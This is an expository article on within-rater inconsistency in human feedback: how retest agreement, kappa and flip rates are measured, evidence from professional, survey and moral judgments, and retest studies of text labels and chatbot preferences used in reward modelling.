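# Within-rater inconsistency and the choice of a feedback format

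## What within-rater inconsistency is and how it is measured

Within-rater inconsistency occurs when a rater gives different answers about the same item on different occasions. A rater is anyone who gives feedback on an item, whether as a score, a choice or a correction. For example, a rater might read two chatbot answers to the same question on Monday and prefer answer A, then reread them on Thursday, with no new information about them, and prefer answer B. Studies in physiotherapy and speech pathology often report how well assessors agree with their own earlier assessments, but studies of language technology almost never do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported this agreement.

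The omission matters for language models because developers train them partly on such judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a single score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters often give graded answers ("A slightly better", "B much better"), but according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the method, almost everyone reduces these to a choice between A and B before training. Monday's answer therefore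 enters the data as "A beats B", and the data don't show that Thursday's would have been the reverse.

The rule that connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.4 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Scores of 12.4 and 11.0 would also give 80%, since only the gap counts. Training does the reverse, starting with recorded choices and finding scores that make those choices most probable.

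Human labels of this sort are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection", among other tasks. Language models now supply many preference labels too, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and model labels for the latest models. Synthetic data has largely replaced human-written example answers, but Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

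### Level, stable pattern and occasion

When raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, four in five may always prefer A while the fifth always prefers B, or each rater may pick B one time in five. The Bradley–Terry formula fits both cases equally well, but only the second involves within-rater inconsistency.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein supplied a vocabulary for the difference in their book *Noise* (2021), which treats judgement as a measurement with the human mind as the instrument. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, where doctors outline the region to be treated. One doctor may consistently outline larger regions than another, which is a difference in level. A doctor may also depart from colleagues on a particular type of tumour, which is a difference in pattern. Some of that second kind of departure comes from passing causes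 such as tiredness or time pressure, and this part is occasion noise. What remains is the stable pattern, the part that would still be there if someone asked again. The components add up as squares:

total noise² = level differences² + stable pattern² + occasion noise²

If each rater labels each item once, as when two raters score two answers from 1 to 10, the labels are enough to estimate level differences between raters but not to separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise.

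| | Short answer | Long answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Rater 1 scores one point higher than Rater 2 on average. Both answers average 5.5, so if the raters differed only in how generous they were overall, Rater 1 would have given two 6s and Rater 2 two 5s. Each actual score is one point away from that. Rater 1 may prefer short answers or may have been in a hurry when scoring the long one, and these four scores are consistent with either explanation.

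If Rater 1 gives 7 and 5 again in a second round of scoring, that supports a lasting preference for short answers, while 5 and 7 would point to chance. A rater's level and stable pattern are present in both rounds, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference in occasion noise. The variance of that difference is twice the variance of occasion noise, so half the average squared difference over many items estimates the variance of occasion noise.

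Statisticians can recover some of the stable pattern without a second round of ratings if it depends on measured features of the items. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) divides the variance in ratings of research papers among the papers, the journals, the judges' general levels, the judges' individual weightings of paper characteristics, and a residual. The judges accounted for more variance than the papers did. In a permutation check, the share for individual weightings collapsed, as expected if those weightings reflect real habits of the judges. But if a judge consistently favors a paper for reasons that the measured characteristics don't capture, that preference is still counted in the residual, along with occasion noise.

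Whether a stable pattern counts as error depends on what the ratings are for. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a person's "true score" as the average they would get over many replications of the measurement, and error as the departure from that average. No definition of a replication is correct for every purpose, so the investigator has to choose which conditions may vary, such as the questions, the raters or the occasions. If only the occasion varies, a rater's lasting tastes belong to the true score. An investigator who ignores occasions will overstate reliability, a danger Lee and Harris point out in coefficients from a single sitting.

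Repeatability (getting the same answer again) can be perfect while validity (measuring what was intended) is poor. If the instructions ask for the more accurate answer but a rater always chooses the longer one, the labels will be consistent but measure the wrong thing, and repeating the comparisons won't reveal this.

### The retest

The direct way to measure within-rater inconsistency is to have the same rater judge the same item twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who returned after three days to judge pairs of chatbot answers they had already judged, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of comparisons. The study reused stored answers instead of generating new ones, so changes in the text could not explain changes in the participants' choices.

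The order in which answers are shown also affects measured consistency. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent if the layout stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time if the two answers are swapped. Shuffling the items between rounds also keeps a mediocre answer from following the same poor one both times. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checked ratings of how similar two responses were by repeating them with the pairs reversed, after what its appendix describes as a substantial delay. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is a good result, but the criterion is lenient, since two ratings picked at random from five equally likely points would be that close 52% of the time.

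The interval between the two ratings is the hardest thing to choose. If it is too short, raters can remember their earlier answers. Suppose a rater would repeat 68% of their answers if they judged every item afresh, but they remember their answers to a quarter of the items and repeat those. Agreement rises to 25% + 75% × 68%, or 76%, though the rater's judgement is no steadier. In the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, 15 of the 56 papers gave too little information to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, so their agreement figures are probably too high.

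A long interval between ratings gives people time to change their minds. Suppose a rater remembers none of their first answers but now holds the opposite view on one item in ten. On those items the chance of repeating the first answer is 32% instead of 68%, and overall agreement drops to 64%. That drop doesn't reflect a fault in the rater. Abercrombie and colleagues mention public events such as the #MeToo movement, which might shift the labels of a whole population. Social Science Space, discussing *Noise*, makes a similar distinction for fingerprint analysis. An analyst who has only the print and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another is showing noise, but an analyst who changes the verdict because of extra information is a different case.

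Agreement tends to fall as the interval between ratings grows. Li and colleagues (2010), whom Abercrombie and colleagues cite, tried one week, two weeks and a month on a task of matching words between translations, and consistency declined steadily. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. Both fading memory and changing views would produce this decline. Memory seems much the more likely cause over minutes and days, but over a month it is harder to say. No single interval removes both problems. Abercrombie and colleagues settled on two weeks for their experiment. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert annotate the same ancient texts three times, five weeks to ten months apart, which keeps memory effects small but gives the expert's reading more time to develop.

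The rater's circumstances in each session affect the result too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without data of their own, that prolonged strain may shift what raters prefer for as long as it lasts. They point out that preference datasets usually contain no record of workload, breaks or time on task. If they are right, two sessions in the same stressful month would make the shift look like part of the rater's stable pattern, whereas sessions before and after a holiday would make it look like occasion noise.

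Retests are also expensive, and people drop out. Of the 30 raters who began the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks, and those who return may well be the more careful ones. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, adds that the extra work can tire raters and lower their standards. He proposes a check that needs only one session, which is to look for circular choices, where a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This check is weak when raters cannot declare a tie, because someone answering by coin flip still produces a non-circular set 75% of the time, so Amidei considers it unsuitable for forced choices. Circles can also arise when a rater compares one pair on grammar and another on fluency, so the check is poorly suited to broad criteria like overall quality.

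### Agreement, kappa and correlation

The simplest summary of a retest is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same answer both times. If a rater marks ten answers as acceptable or unacceptable and gives eight of them the same mark on the retest, raw agreement is 80%.

Raw agreement can flatter a rater when one answer is much more common than the other. Take 100 chatbot answers with these marks:

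| | Acceptable the second time | Unacceptable the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable the first time | 84 | 6 |
| Unacceptable the first time | 6 | 4 |

Raw agreement is 88%, yet of the ten answers that the rater first called unacceptable, only four got that mark again. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P(A) for observed agreement and P(E) for the agreement to expect by chance, the formula, as Amidei gives it, is

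κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

This rater says "acceptable" 90% of the time on each occasion, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the two marks had been equally common, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 pairs in a check and another accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs but had a kappa of 0. The arithmetic is the same for one person rating on two occasions. Kappa corrects for the misleadingly high agreement, but a kappa of 0 here doesn't prove that the raters can't recognise a bad pair, because 200 pairs with a single rejection contain almost no evidence either way. Shvets needed the correction for a similar reason. Her expert divided texts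 into segments, and since most lines start no segment in either reading, raw agreement on the boundaries would have been high whatever the expert did. Raw agreement and kappa are best reported together, along with how often the rater used each answer.

The usual summary for numerical scores is the test–retest correlation. If a rater gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the first occasion and 4, 2, 8 and 6 on the second, the correlation is 0.6. In classical test theory, this means that 60% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between the items as this rater sees them, and 40% comes from occasion noise. A uniform shift does not affect the correlation, so second scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9 would correlate perfectly with the first set even though every score is different.

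The correlation between a rater's two sets of scores also depends on how varied the items are. Suppose occasion noise has a variance of 1. If the items' true scores have a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If their variance is 1, the correlation is 0.5, even though the rater is equally steady. Lee and Harris describe a companion figure, the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of observed scores around true scores. Here it is one point for both sets of items. It is a better measure of a rater's steadiness, but it cannot be compared across different scales.

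### From retest agreement to flip rate

Retest agreement compares two answers from the same rater, and either may be the unusual one. A reward model normally gets just one answer from each rater about each pair, so the flip rate is more useful for training. The flip rate is the chance that a rater, on a single occasion, gives the opposite of their more usual answer.

Suppose a rater choosing between A and B gives their usual answer with probability q each time, independently. The two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so retest agreement is

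a = q² + (1 − q)²

This rearranges to 2q² − 2q + 1 = a. Since q is at least one half by definition, the solution is

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 68% gives 2a − 1 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so q is 80% and the flip rate is 20%. At that rate, out of 100 items judged twice, 64 get the usual answer both times, 32 get one of each, and 4 get the unusual answer both times. That makes 68 matching pairs and 32 + 8 = 40 unusual answers out of 200. When A and B are equally common choices, 2a − 1 also equals kappa, so in that case a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to a flip rate of 20%.

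Independence is a strong assumption, and memory violates it. When raters remember their earlier answers, the estimated flip rate is too low. The rater above whose recollections raised agreement from 68% to 76% would seem to have a flip rate of 14%. Agreement below 50% gives no solution for the flip rate. If it is too far below 50% to be chance, something systematic is reversing the answers, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand option when the researchers have swapped the sides.

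The formula also assumes that every item is equally hard, which is unlikely. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, which suggests that q varies, though the sample was small. If d = 2q − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for an answer that never changes, then agreement on one item is (1 + d²)/2. Overall agreement of 68% means that the average of d² is 0.36, but it does not determine the average of d. Because d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so its average is at least 0.36. An average can never exceed the square root of the average square, so the average of d is at most 0.6. The mean of q therefore lies between 68% and 80%.

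The upper end is the case where every item has the same q. At the lower end, the rater never wavers on 36% of the items and is flipping a coin on the other 64%. In general the mean of q lies between a itself and the value from the formula, which gives these ranges for the flip rate:

| Retest agreement | Flip rate if all items are alike | Highest possible mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 5% |
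| 90% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 20% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

More repeats per item can narrow the range, but a third answer doesn't help. The chance that three answers all match is 1 − 3q(1 − q), and the chance that two match is 1 − 2q(1 − q), so both depend only on q(1 − q). A fourth answer does help. If q were 80% on every item, four answers would split two against two on about 15% of items. If the rater were certain about 36% of the items and flipping a coin on the rest, four answers would split evenly on 24% of items.

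## How consistent professionals and survey respondents are with themselves

Psychologists had professionals judge the same cases twice long before reward models existed. Ashton (2000) reviewed this research, including only studies whose cases reasonably resembled the professionals' everyday work. Most came from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

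Some of the studies repeated cases within one session, which measures what Ashton calls internal consistency. Others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later, which measures temporal stability. Average reliability differed between the two kinds of retest and between fields. Figures from one kind of retest can't substitute for figures from the other, because a repeat within one session makes earlier answers easiest to remember and keeps the day, the weather and most of the person's circumstances the same.

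Ashton's average test–retest correlation across all fields was .78. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) used his figures to correct for measurement error in 31 studies of how accurately people judge. They used an average of .73 for medicine, which may also cover psychology because Ashton grouped the two. They had no separate figure for teachers or psychologists, so they assumed .90, which they acknowledge is more generous than the general average.

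A correlation of .78 puts occasion noise at 22% of the variance in a professional's scores. It's possible to translate this into choices. Suppose someone scores two randomly chosen cases on two occasions, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If r is the test–retest correlation, the chance that the same case comes out ahead both times is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .78 this is 78%, and for r = .73 it is 76%. The average flip rate is 1/2 − arcsin(√r)/π, which gives about 16% and 17%. These professionals look more consistent than the ten people who repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot answers, but the comparison is rough because two answers to the same question are probably closer in quality than two patients picked at random.

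A second review, *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2021), covered studies in which people judge many cases that differ on a few features, such as job offers with different salaries and commutes. Researchers use these judgments to work out how much weight each person gives to each feature. Only 164 of the 955 studies reported a test–retest reliability, which averaged .78, the same as in the first review. Reliability may well have been lower in the other 791, since researchers who plan a retest are probably more careful in other ways too.

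Zhu and colleagues also tested 16 factors that might affect reliability, and 14 made no detectable difference. Reliability was higher when people answered on paper than on the web, and when they said what they would do than when they reported attitudes or perceptions.

### Software estimates and wine scores

Individual judgements can change a lot even when the correlation between them is fairly high. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for various programming tasks. The consultants made 20 estimates in each of three half-day sessions, held about a month apart. Six tasks appeared in two sessions, and the researchers assumed that nobody would notice the repeats among so many other tasks.

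Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the larger estimate by the smaller and subtracted one, so 10 hours followed by 15 counts as a difference of 50%. The differences averaged 71% and exceeded 25% in 28 of the 42 pairs. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30 for the same task. Yet the correlation between first and second estimates was .7, not far below Ashton's average. The wide range of task sizes, from about an hour's work to a week or more, helps keep the correlation high.

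The second estimate was higher than the first in 18 pairs, lower in 17 and identical in 7. Because the changes had no common direction, they look much more like occasion noise than learning, though a consultant might have understood the system better by the third month.

Adding up the six tasks reduced the typical difference only from 50% for single tasks to 36% for the totals. High and low errors partly cancel in a total, but one big task can dominate it, as the 80-hour estimate did for one consultant.

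The consultant in the study whose estimates changed least, by a median of 11%, was consistent but not accurate. In an earlier experiment that compared estimates with the hours actually worked, this consultant had been off by a median of 81%. Seven people are too few to show whether consistent estimators are generally accurate. Removing this consultant changes the correlation between inconsistency and error from −0.3 to 0.4.

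Wine judges are less consistent than most professionals. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year over four years. Each panel tasted 30 wines in a sitting, including three glasses from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges placed all three glasses in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

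*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared wine with six other fields and found that wine judges were, on average, substantially less reliable. In every field, people agreed with themselves more than with each other. Individuals in every field also varied enormously, so a profession's average is a poor guide to any one member.

### Occasion noise and its causes

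Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) brought this kind of inconsistency to a wide audience in *Noise*. They ask readers to imagine the same doctor or judge deciding differently in the morning and the afternoon, or on Monday and Wednesday. In a newspaper essay from the same year, *Good Moods Often Lead to Bad Judgments*, they write that judgement is surprisingly dependent on mood. Peter (2021), in a blog review of *Noise*, picks out two of the book's examples: doctors are more likely to order tests for morning patients than for the last patients of the day, and university admissions officers give more weight to academic attributes on cloudy days.

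Neither example is a retest, because the morning and late patients are different people, as are the applicants whose files came up on cloudy and sunny days. Kahneman told The Conversation that nobody can identify noise in a particular judgement, only in a set of them. With enough cases, the other differences may average out, but patients who book late appointments could still differ from those who come early.

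Even a real effect of this kind may explain very little of a person's inconsistency. Suppose doctors order a test for 60% of their morning patients and 50% of their late ones, with equal numbers of each. Each group is 5 percentage points from the overall rate of 55%. The gap would matter to patients, but time of day would account for only 0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45), or about 1%, of the variance in decisions. If occasion noise made up 22% of the variance, time of day would explain about a twentieth of that noise.

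The same difficulty applies to mood. An experiment that puts one group in a good mood and another in a bad one can show that mood shifts the average answer. To find out how much of a person's inconsistency comes from mood, researchers would have to test each person in both moods.

Hodgson's wine judges provide some evidence against attributing too much inconsistency to such causes. They tasted the three identical glasses in a single sitting, so the weather and the day of the week can't explain the differences in their scores. Tiredness over the 30 wines might still have affected the scores, as might the wine just before each glass, which was different each time.

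The evidence that the preceding case matters is better. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, and the merits of the cases did not explain this. A similar effect may have influenced Grimstad and Jørgensen's consultants, since the repeated tasks followed different tasks the second time.

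There is also good evidence that consistency depends on the nature of the task. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite earlier research in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers. They also cite findings that people become more consistent when the presentation makes the relevant information stand out, and that time pressure may make them less consistent. Task features are the easiest of the proposed causes for anyone collecting judgements to change.

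### The objection from judgement analysis

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, welcomed the book but pointed out that their field had been studying the problem since 1955. Their method, judgement analysis, is also called policy capturing. A researcher fits a regression to one person's judgements, using the features of the cases as predictors. The part the regression explains is the person's "judgement policy", and the remainder is inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues match the policy to stable pattern noise and the inconsistency to occasion noise.

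The match is loose in one respect, because a person's policy includes everything they share with their colleagues, such as the view that sicker patients need more treatment, and Kahneman and colleagues would not call that noise.

Doherty and colleagues mainly object to calling a lasting difference between people noise. A policy reflects someone's goals, values, training and experience, and they think that differences in policy often reveal "the grounds for honest differences of opinion". They describe a US agency whose investigators set different fines for trucking companies that had committed identical safety violations. When the investigators judged a common set of cases, analysts could show them how much they disagreed and which criteria each weighted more heavily. The investigators then discussed those weights and agreed on a shared formula.

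Kahneman might not dispute this. He told The Conversation that diversity of opinion is often desirable and that noise is variability "where you don't want it". An agency that sets fines wants one answer for identical violations, so the differences between investigators were unwanted whatever their source. But measuring the total disagreement would not have identified what the agency needed to discuss, and averaging the fines would have settled a policy question without anyone noticing it.

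Judgement analysis also shows how inconsistency within people can pass for disagreement between them. For two people judging the same cases, the correlation between their judgements is approximately

r = G × R₁ × R₂

G measures how similar two people's policies are, and R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each person sticks to their own policy. Doherty and colleagues report a study in which 16 insurance managers judged job applicants, with R values from .45 to .70. If two managers had identical policies and R values of .70, their judgments would correlate at only .49, and each might reasonably conclude that the other had different priorities. Doherty and colleagues quote the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who argued that people in this position start to suspect each other of hidden motives.

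The same formula can be used to check the method. If one person judges the cases twice, G is 1 and the retest correlation should be R². For experts, Kaufmann and colleagues found an average R of .83 before correcting for measurement error, which implies a retest correlation of .69. Ashton's average retest correlation is .78. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but a gap in this direction is expected because a simple regression misses some consistent patterns and counts them as error. For example, a doctor may react to an unusual combination of symptoms in the same way every time. Judgement analysis therefore tends to overstate occasion noise, here at 31% of the variance instead of 22%.

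### Why answers move

So far we have assumed that each person has a settled view and reports it with some random error. Inconsistent answers have at least two other possible explanations, and under both, the person may not have a settled view.

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed one explanation in 1964 for why survey respondents change their answers. He had data from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave matters like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed their answers, but answers four years apart correlated about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have differed more after four years than after two. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest answered as if tossing a coin. He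 called the coin-toss answers non-attitudes because the people who gave them had no opinion to report.

But random error around a fixed opinion also produces agreement that doesn't change with time. Christopher Achen argued this in 1975 and attributed much of the instability to vague questions rather than to the respondents. A single retest can't separate the two explanations, just as it can't show whether a rater wavers a little on every item or a lot on some. A researcher again needs at least four answers from each person to see whether the changes are concentrated in some people.

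The psychologist Paul Slovic is the best-known advocate of the other explanation, constructed preferences. On this view, people often work out what they prefer when someone asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments published in 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People give more weight to the size of the prize when setting a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing.

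People who construct a preference when asked can still be highly consistent. If the same question brings the same considerations to mind, they will construct the same answer again. High retest agreement is therefore no evidence that the preference existed beforehand. Researchers can test for this by changing the question or its context and checking whether answers shift in a predictable direction.

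| | Same question asked many times | Question asked in a different form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with random error | Each person has a usual answer and sometimes departs from it | The usual answer stays the same |
| Non-attitude | Some people never change, and others split about evenly | No settled answer appears in either form |
| Constructed preference | Answers are steady if the circumstances are the same | Many people shift in the same direction |

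These are pure cases, and one person can fit different rows on different topics. The average of someone's repeated answers converges on their preference if it is fixed, on an even split if they have a non-attitude, and on whatever that form of the question tends to produce if their preference is constructed.

In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 students rated 50 imaginary power plants and other utilities, then rated them again two weeks later. Regression models of the students' ratings were more repeatable than the ratings themselves. Some advantage is expected, because a regression on 50 ratings averages out much of the random error. But the students must also have weighed the information in a stable way, since random ratings would have produced different weights each time.

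The students also had to describe their own strategies. Descriptions given after rating the plants generally led to more repeatable predictions than those given before. This would make sense if some students discovered or built their policy by making the judgements. The 33 students differed so much from one another that it would be unwise to summarise them in one row of the table.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On contested cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common where people took longer to answer and found the decision harder. This pattern could reflect a real preference for one patient that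 is too weak to determine every answer, or people working the problem out afresh in each session. It is harder to explain as random choice, which should be quick and easy.

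## What happens when raters label the same text or model answer twice

Retests like the kidney experiment are rare in work on language models. The 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found are less than 0.07% of the archive they searched, though that fraction slightly exaggerates the neglect because many of the other papers involve no human labels. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation. Authors who explained why they had repeated items usually mentioned quality control, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency might reveal something about the item.

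The habit doesn't seem to have changed since. In late 2025, for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data or managed people who did. Very few had measured retest agreement. One asked whether it meant checking over your own work, and added, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Most calculated agreement between raters instead, partly because they felt outsiders would not accept their labels without it. The ten were recruited for their varied experience and aren't a representative sample, but their answers fit the results of the literature search.

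Two of the ten saw a particular use for retests. One called them "low-hanging fruit" for judging the quality of a rater. The other thought they mattered most in subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work through the data. That is a good reason to run a retest, but also to interpret the result carefully, since someone who relabels the first hundred items after finishing the whole set may contradict their earlier labels because of what they have learned.

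### Labelling text

In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 people labelled 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later. In one task they judged whether a text was offensive, and in another whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. In the third, entailment, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the fourth, anaphora, they judged whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything.

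| Task | Possible labels | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers had expected the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones. The results didn't divide that way. Sentiment has the lowest retest agreement, but it has three labels, so a rater is less likely to repeat a label by chance. If raters used all the labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50% with two labels and 33% with three. Correcting for that, as kappa does, gives 0.49 for offence, 0.54 for sentiment, 0.59 for entailment and 0.61 for anaphora. Sentiment may therefore not be the least consistent task, though these figures are rough because raters surely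 didn't use the labels equally often.

The original labellers had disagreed a lot on all 200 texts. Agreement would presumably have been higher than 74.2% on easier texts.

The raters differed little in consistency. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. If all the raters had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 texts. Replacing the few least consistent raters in this experiment would therefore have improved overall consistency very little.

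According to the last two columns of the table, two different raters gave a text different labels 33% of the time, and a single rater who labeled it twice, two weeks apart, gave it different labels 26% of the time. So more than three-quarters of the apparent disagreement between raters would remain if the same person had given both labels.

An earlier experiment produced almost the same retest figure. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), native German speakers fluent in English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. Of the 28 who finished both rounds, the researchers analysed the 22 who had passed every attention check. These raters repeated 74.5% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.49. If every text was equally hard, that corresponds to a flip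 rate of 15%. If difficulty varied, the average flip rate could be higher, but not above 25.5%.

Half of the texts were in German and half in English, and half of the texts switched language between rounds. People tend to find insults milder in a second language, so the researchers expected less agreement on the texts that switched. They found slightly more, 76.9% against 72.3% for texts that stayed in the same language. This slightly eases the concern that raters repeated their labels from memory, because they should remember a text and their earlier answer more easily when the words are the same. Agreement also didn't decline further between two weeks and eight, though too few raters returned late for this to be strong evidence.

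Raters' retest agreement in this experiment ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The rater at 20% can't just have been guessing, because guessing between two labels gives about 50% agreement, and over 96 texts chance would practically never produce 20%. Something must have reversed this person's answers. They may have confused the two response options, which the researchers shuffled, although they labelled all eight attention checks correctly. Without this rater, average agreement would be about 77%.

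Abercrombie and colleagues found only one earlier figure for within-rater agreement on a similar task, a kappa of 0.89 for experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision. Training may have made those experts more consistent, or their texts may have been clearer.

The majority label of the 22 raters was much more consistent than a typical rater's labels, staying the same from one round to the next on 88.4% of texts. A few people changing their minds rarely changes the majority in a group of 22. The majority labels that did change were probably on texts where the group was almost evenly split.

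### Ambiguity or difference of opinion

When raters disagree about a text, the text may be unclear or the raters may hold different views. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that a retest would distinguish these causes. They reasoned that raters with different views should each repeat their own label, so agreement should be low between raters but high within each rater. They expected both kinds of agreement to be low on an ambiguous text, because each rater would waver.

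The researchers sorted their 200 texts by how well raters agreed with themselves and with each other. Both kinds of agreement were high for 40% of texts and low for 36.5%. For another 14.5%, raters agreed with themselves but not with each other, the pattern the researchers expected from differences of opinion. For the other 9%, raters agreed with each other but not with themselves, which the researchers thought would arise mainly from chance or systematic error.

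To check the scheme, two researchers with a background in the field read texts that had produced disagreement or inconsistency and classified each one as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their classifications had no detectable relation to the agreement figures, and Abercrombie and colleagues say they failed to validate the scheme.

The check itself may be at fault, because the two researchers often disagreed about which texts were ambiguous and which were subjective. Their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora, and they had to settle the differences by discussion. With descriptions this unreliable, the check could not have confirmed the scheme even if it were correct.

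Sixteen raters are also too few to assign a single text to a group reliably. Each text's retest figure is the share of 16 raters who repeated their label, and chance can easily shift that count by two or three. Judging by the spread of the figures, this sampling error accounts for roughly 40% of the variance between texts. Many texts must have ended up in the wrong group, so the idea remains untested.

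In the hate speech data, raters tended to disagree with each other on the same texts where they contradicted themselves, with a correlation of 0.62. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because inconsistency alone lowers agreement between people, as it did for the insurance managers. So when raters contradict themselves on a text, their disagreement with each other doesn't show whether they also hold different views.

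### Choosing between model answers

There is less evidence on how consistently raters choose between two chatbot answers than on how consistently they label text as hateful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who returned after three days repeated 68% of their preferences. The questions came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, and only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. For each participant, the researchers kept the 15 pairs out of 100 in which this information made the most substantial difference. Such noticeable differences should have made the participants' choices easier to repeat.

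Participants could say that an answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same. The published counts are small enough that the uncertainty matters:

| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

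These Wilson intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent. They aren't, because ten people made seven or eight each, and some people are probably more consistent than others. A correlation of only 0.1 between the results of one person's comparisons would widen the overall interval to about 54% to 80%.

Raters repeated their strong preferences 15 percentage points more often than their slight ones, with an interval from about −7 to 37. Strong preferences probably are more repeatable, and the kidney experiment found something similar when people had trouble deciding, but these 75 comparisons alone don't establish it.

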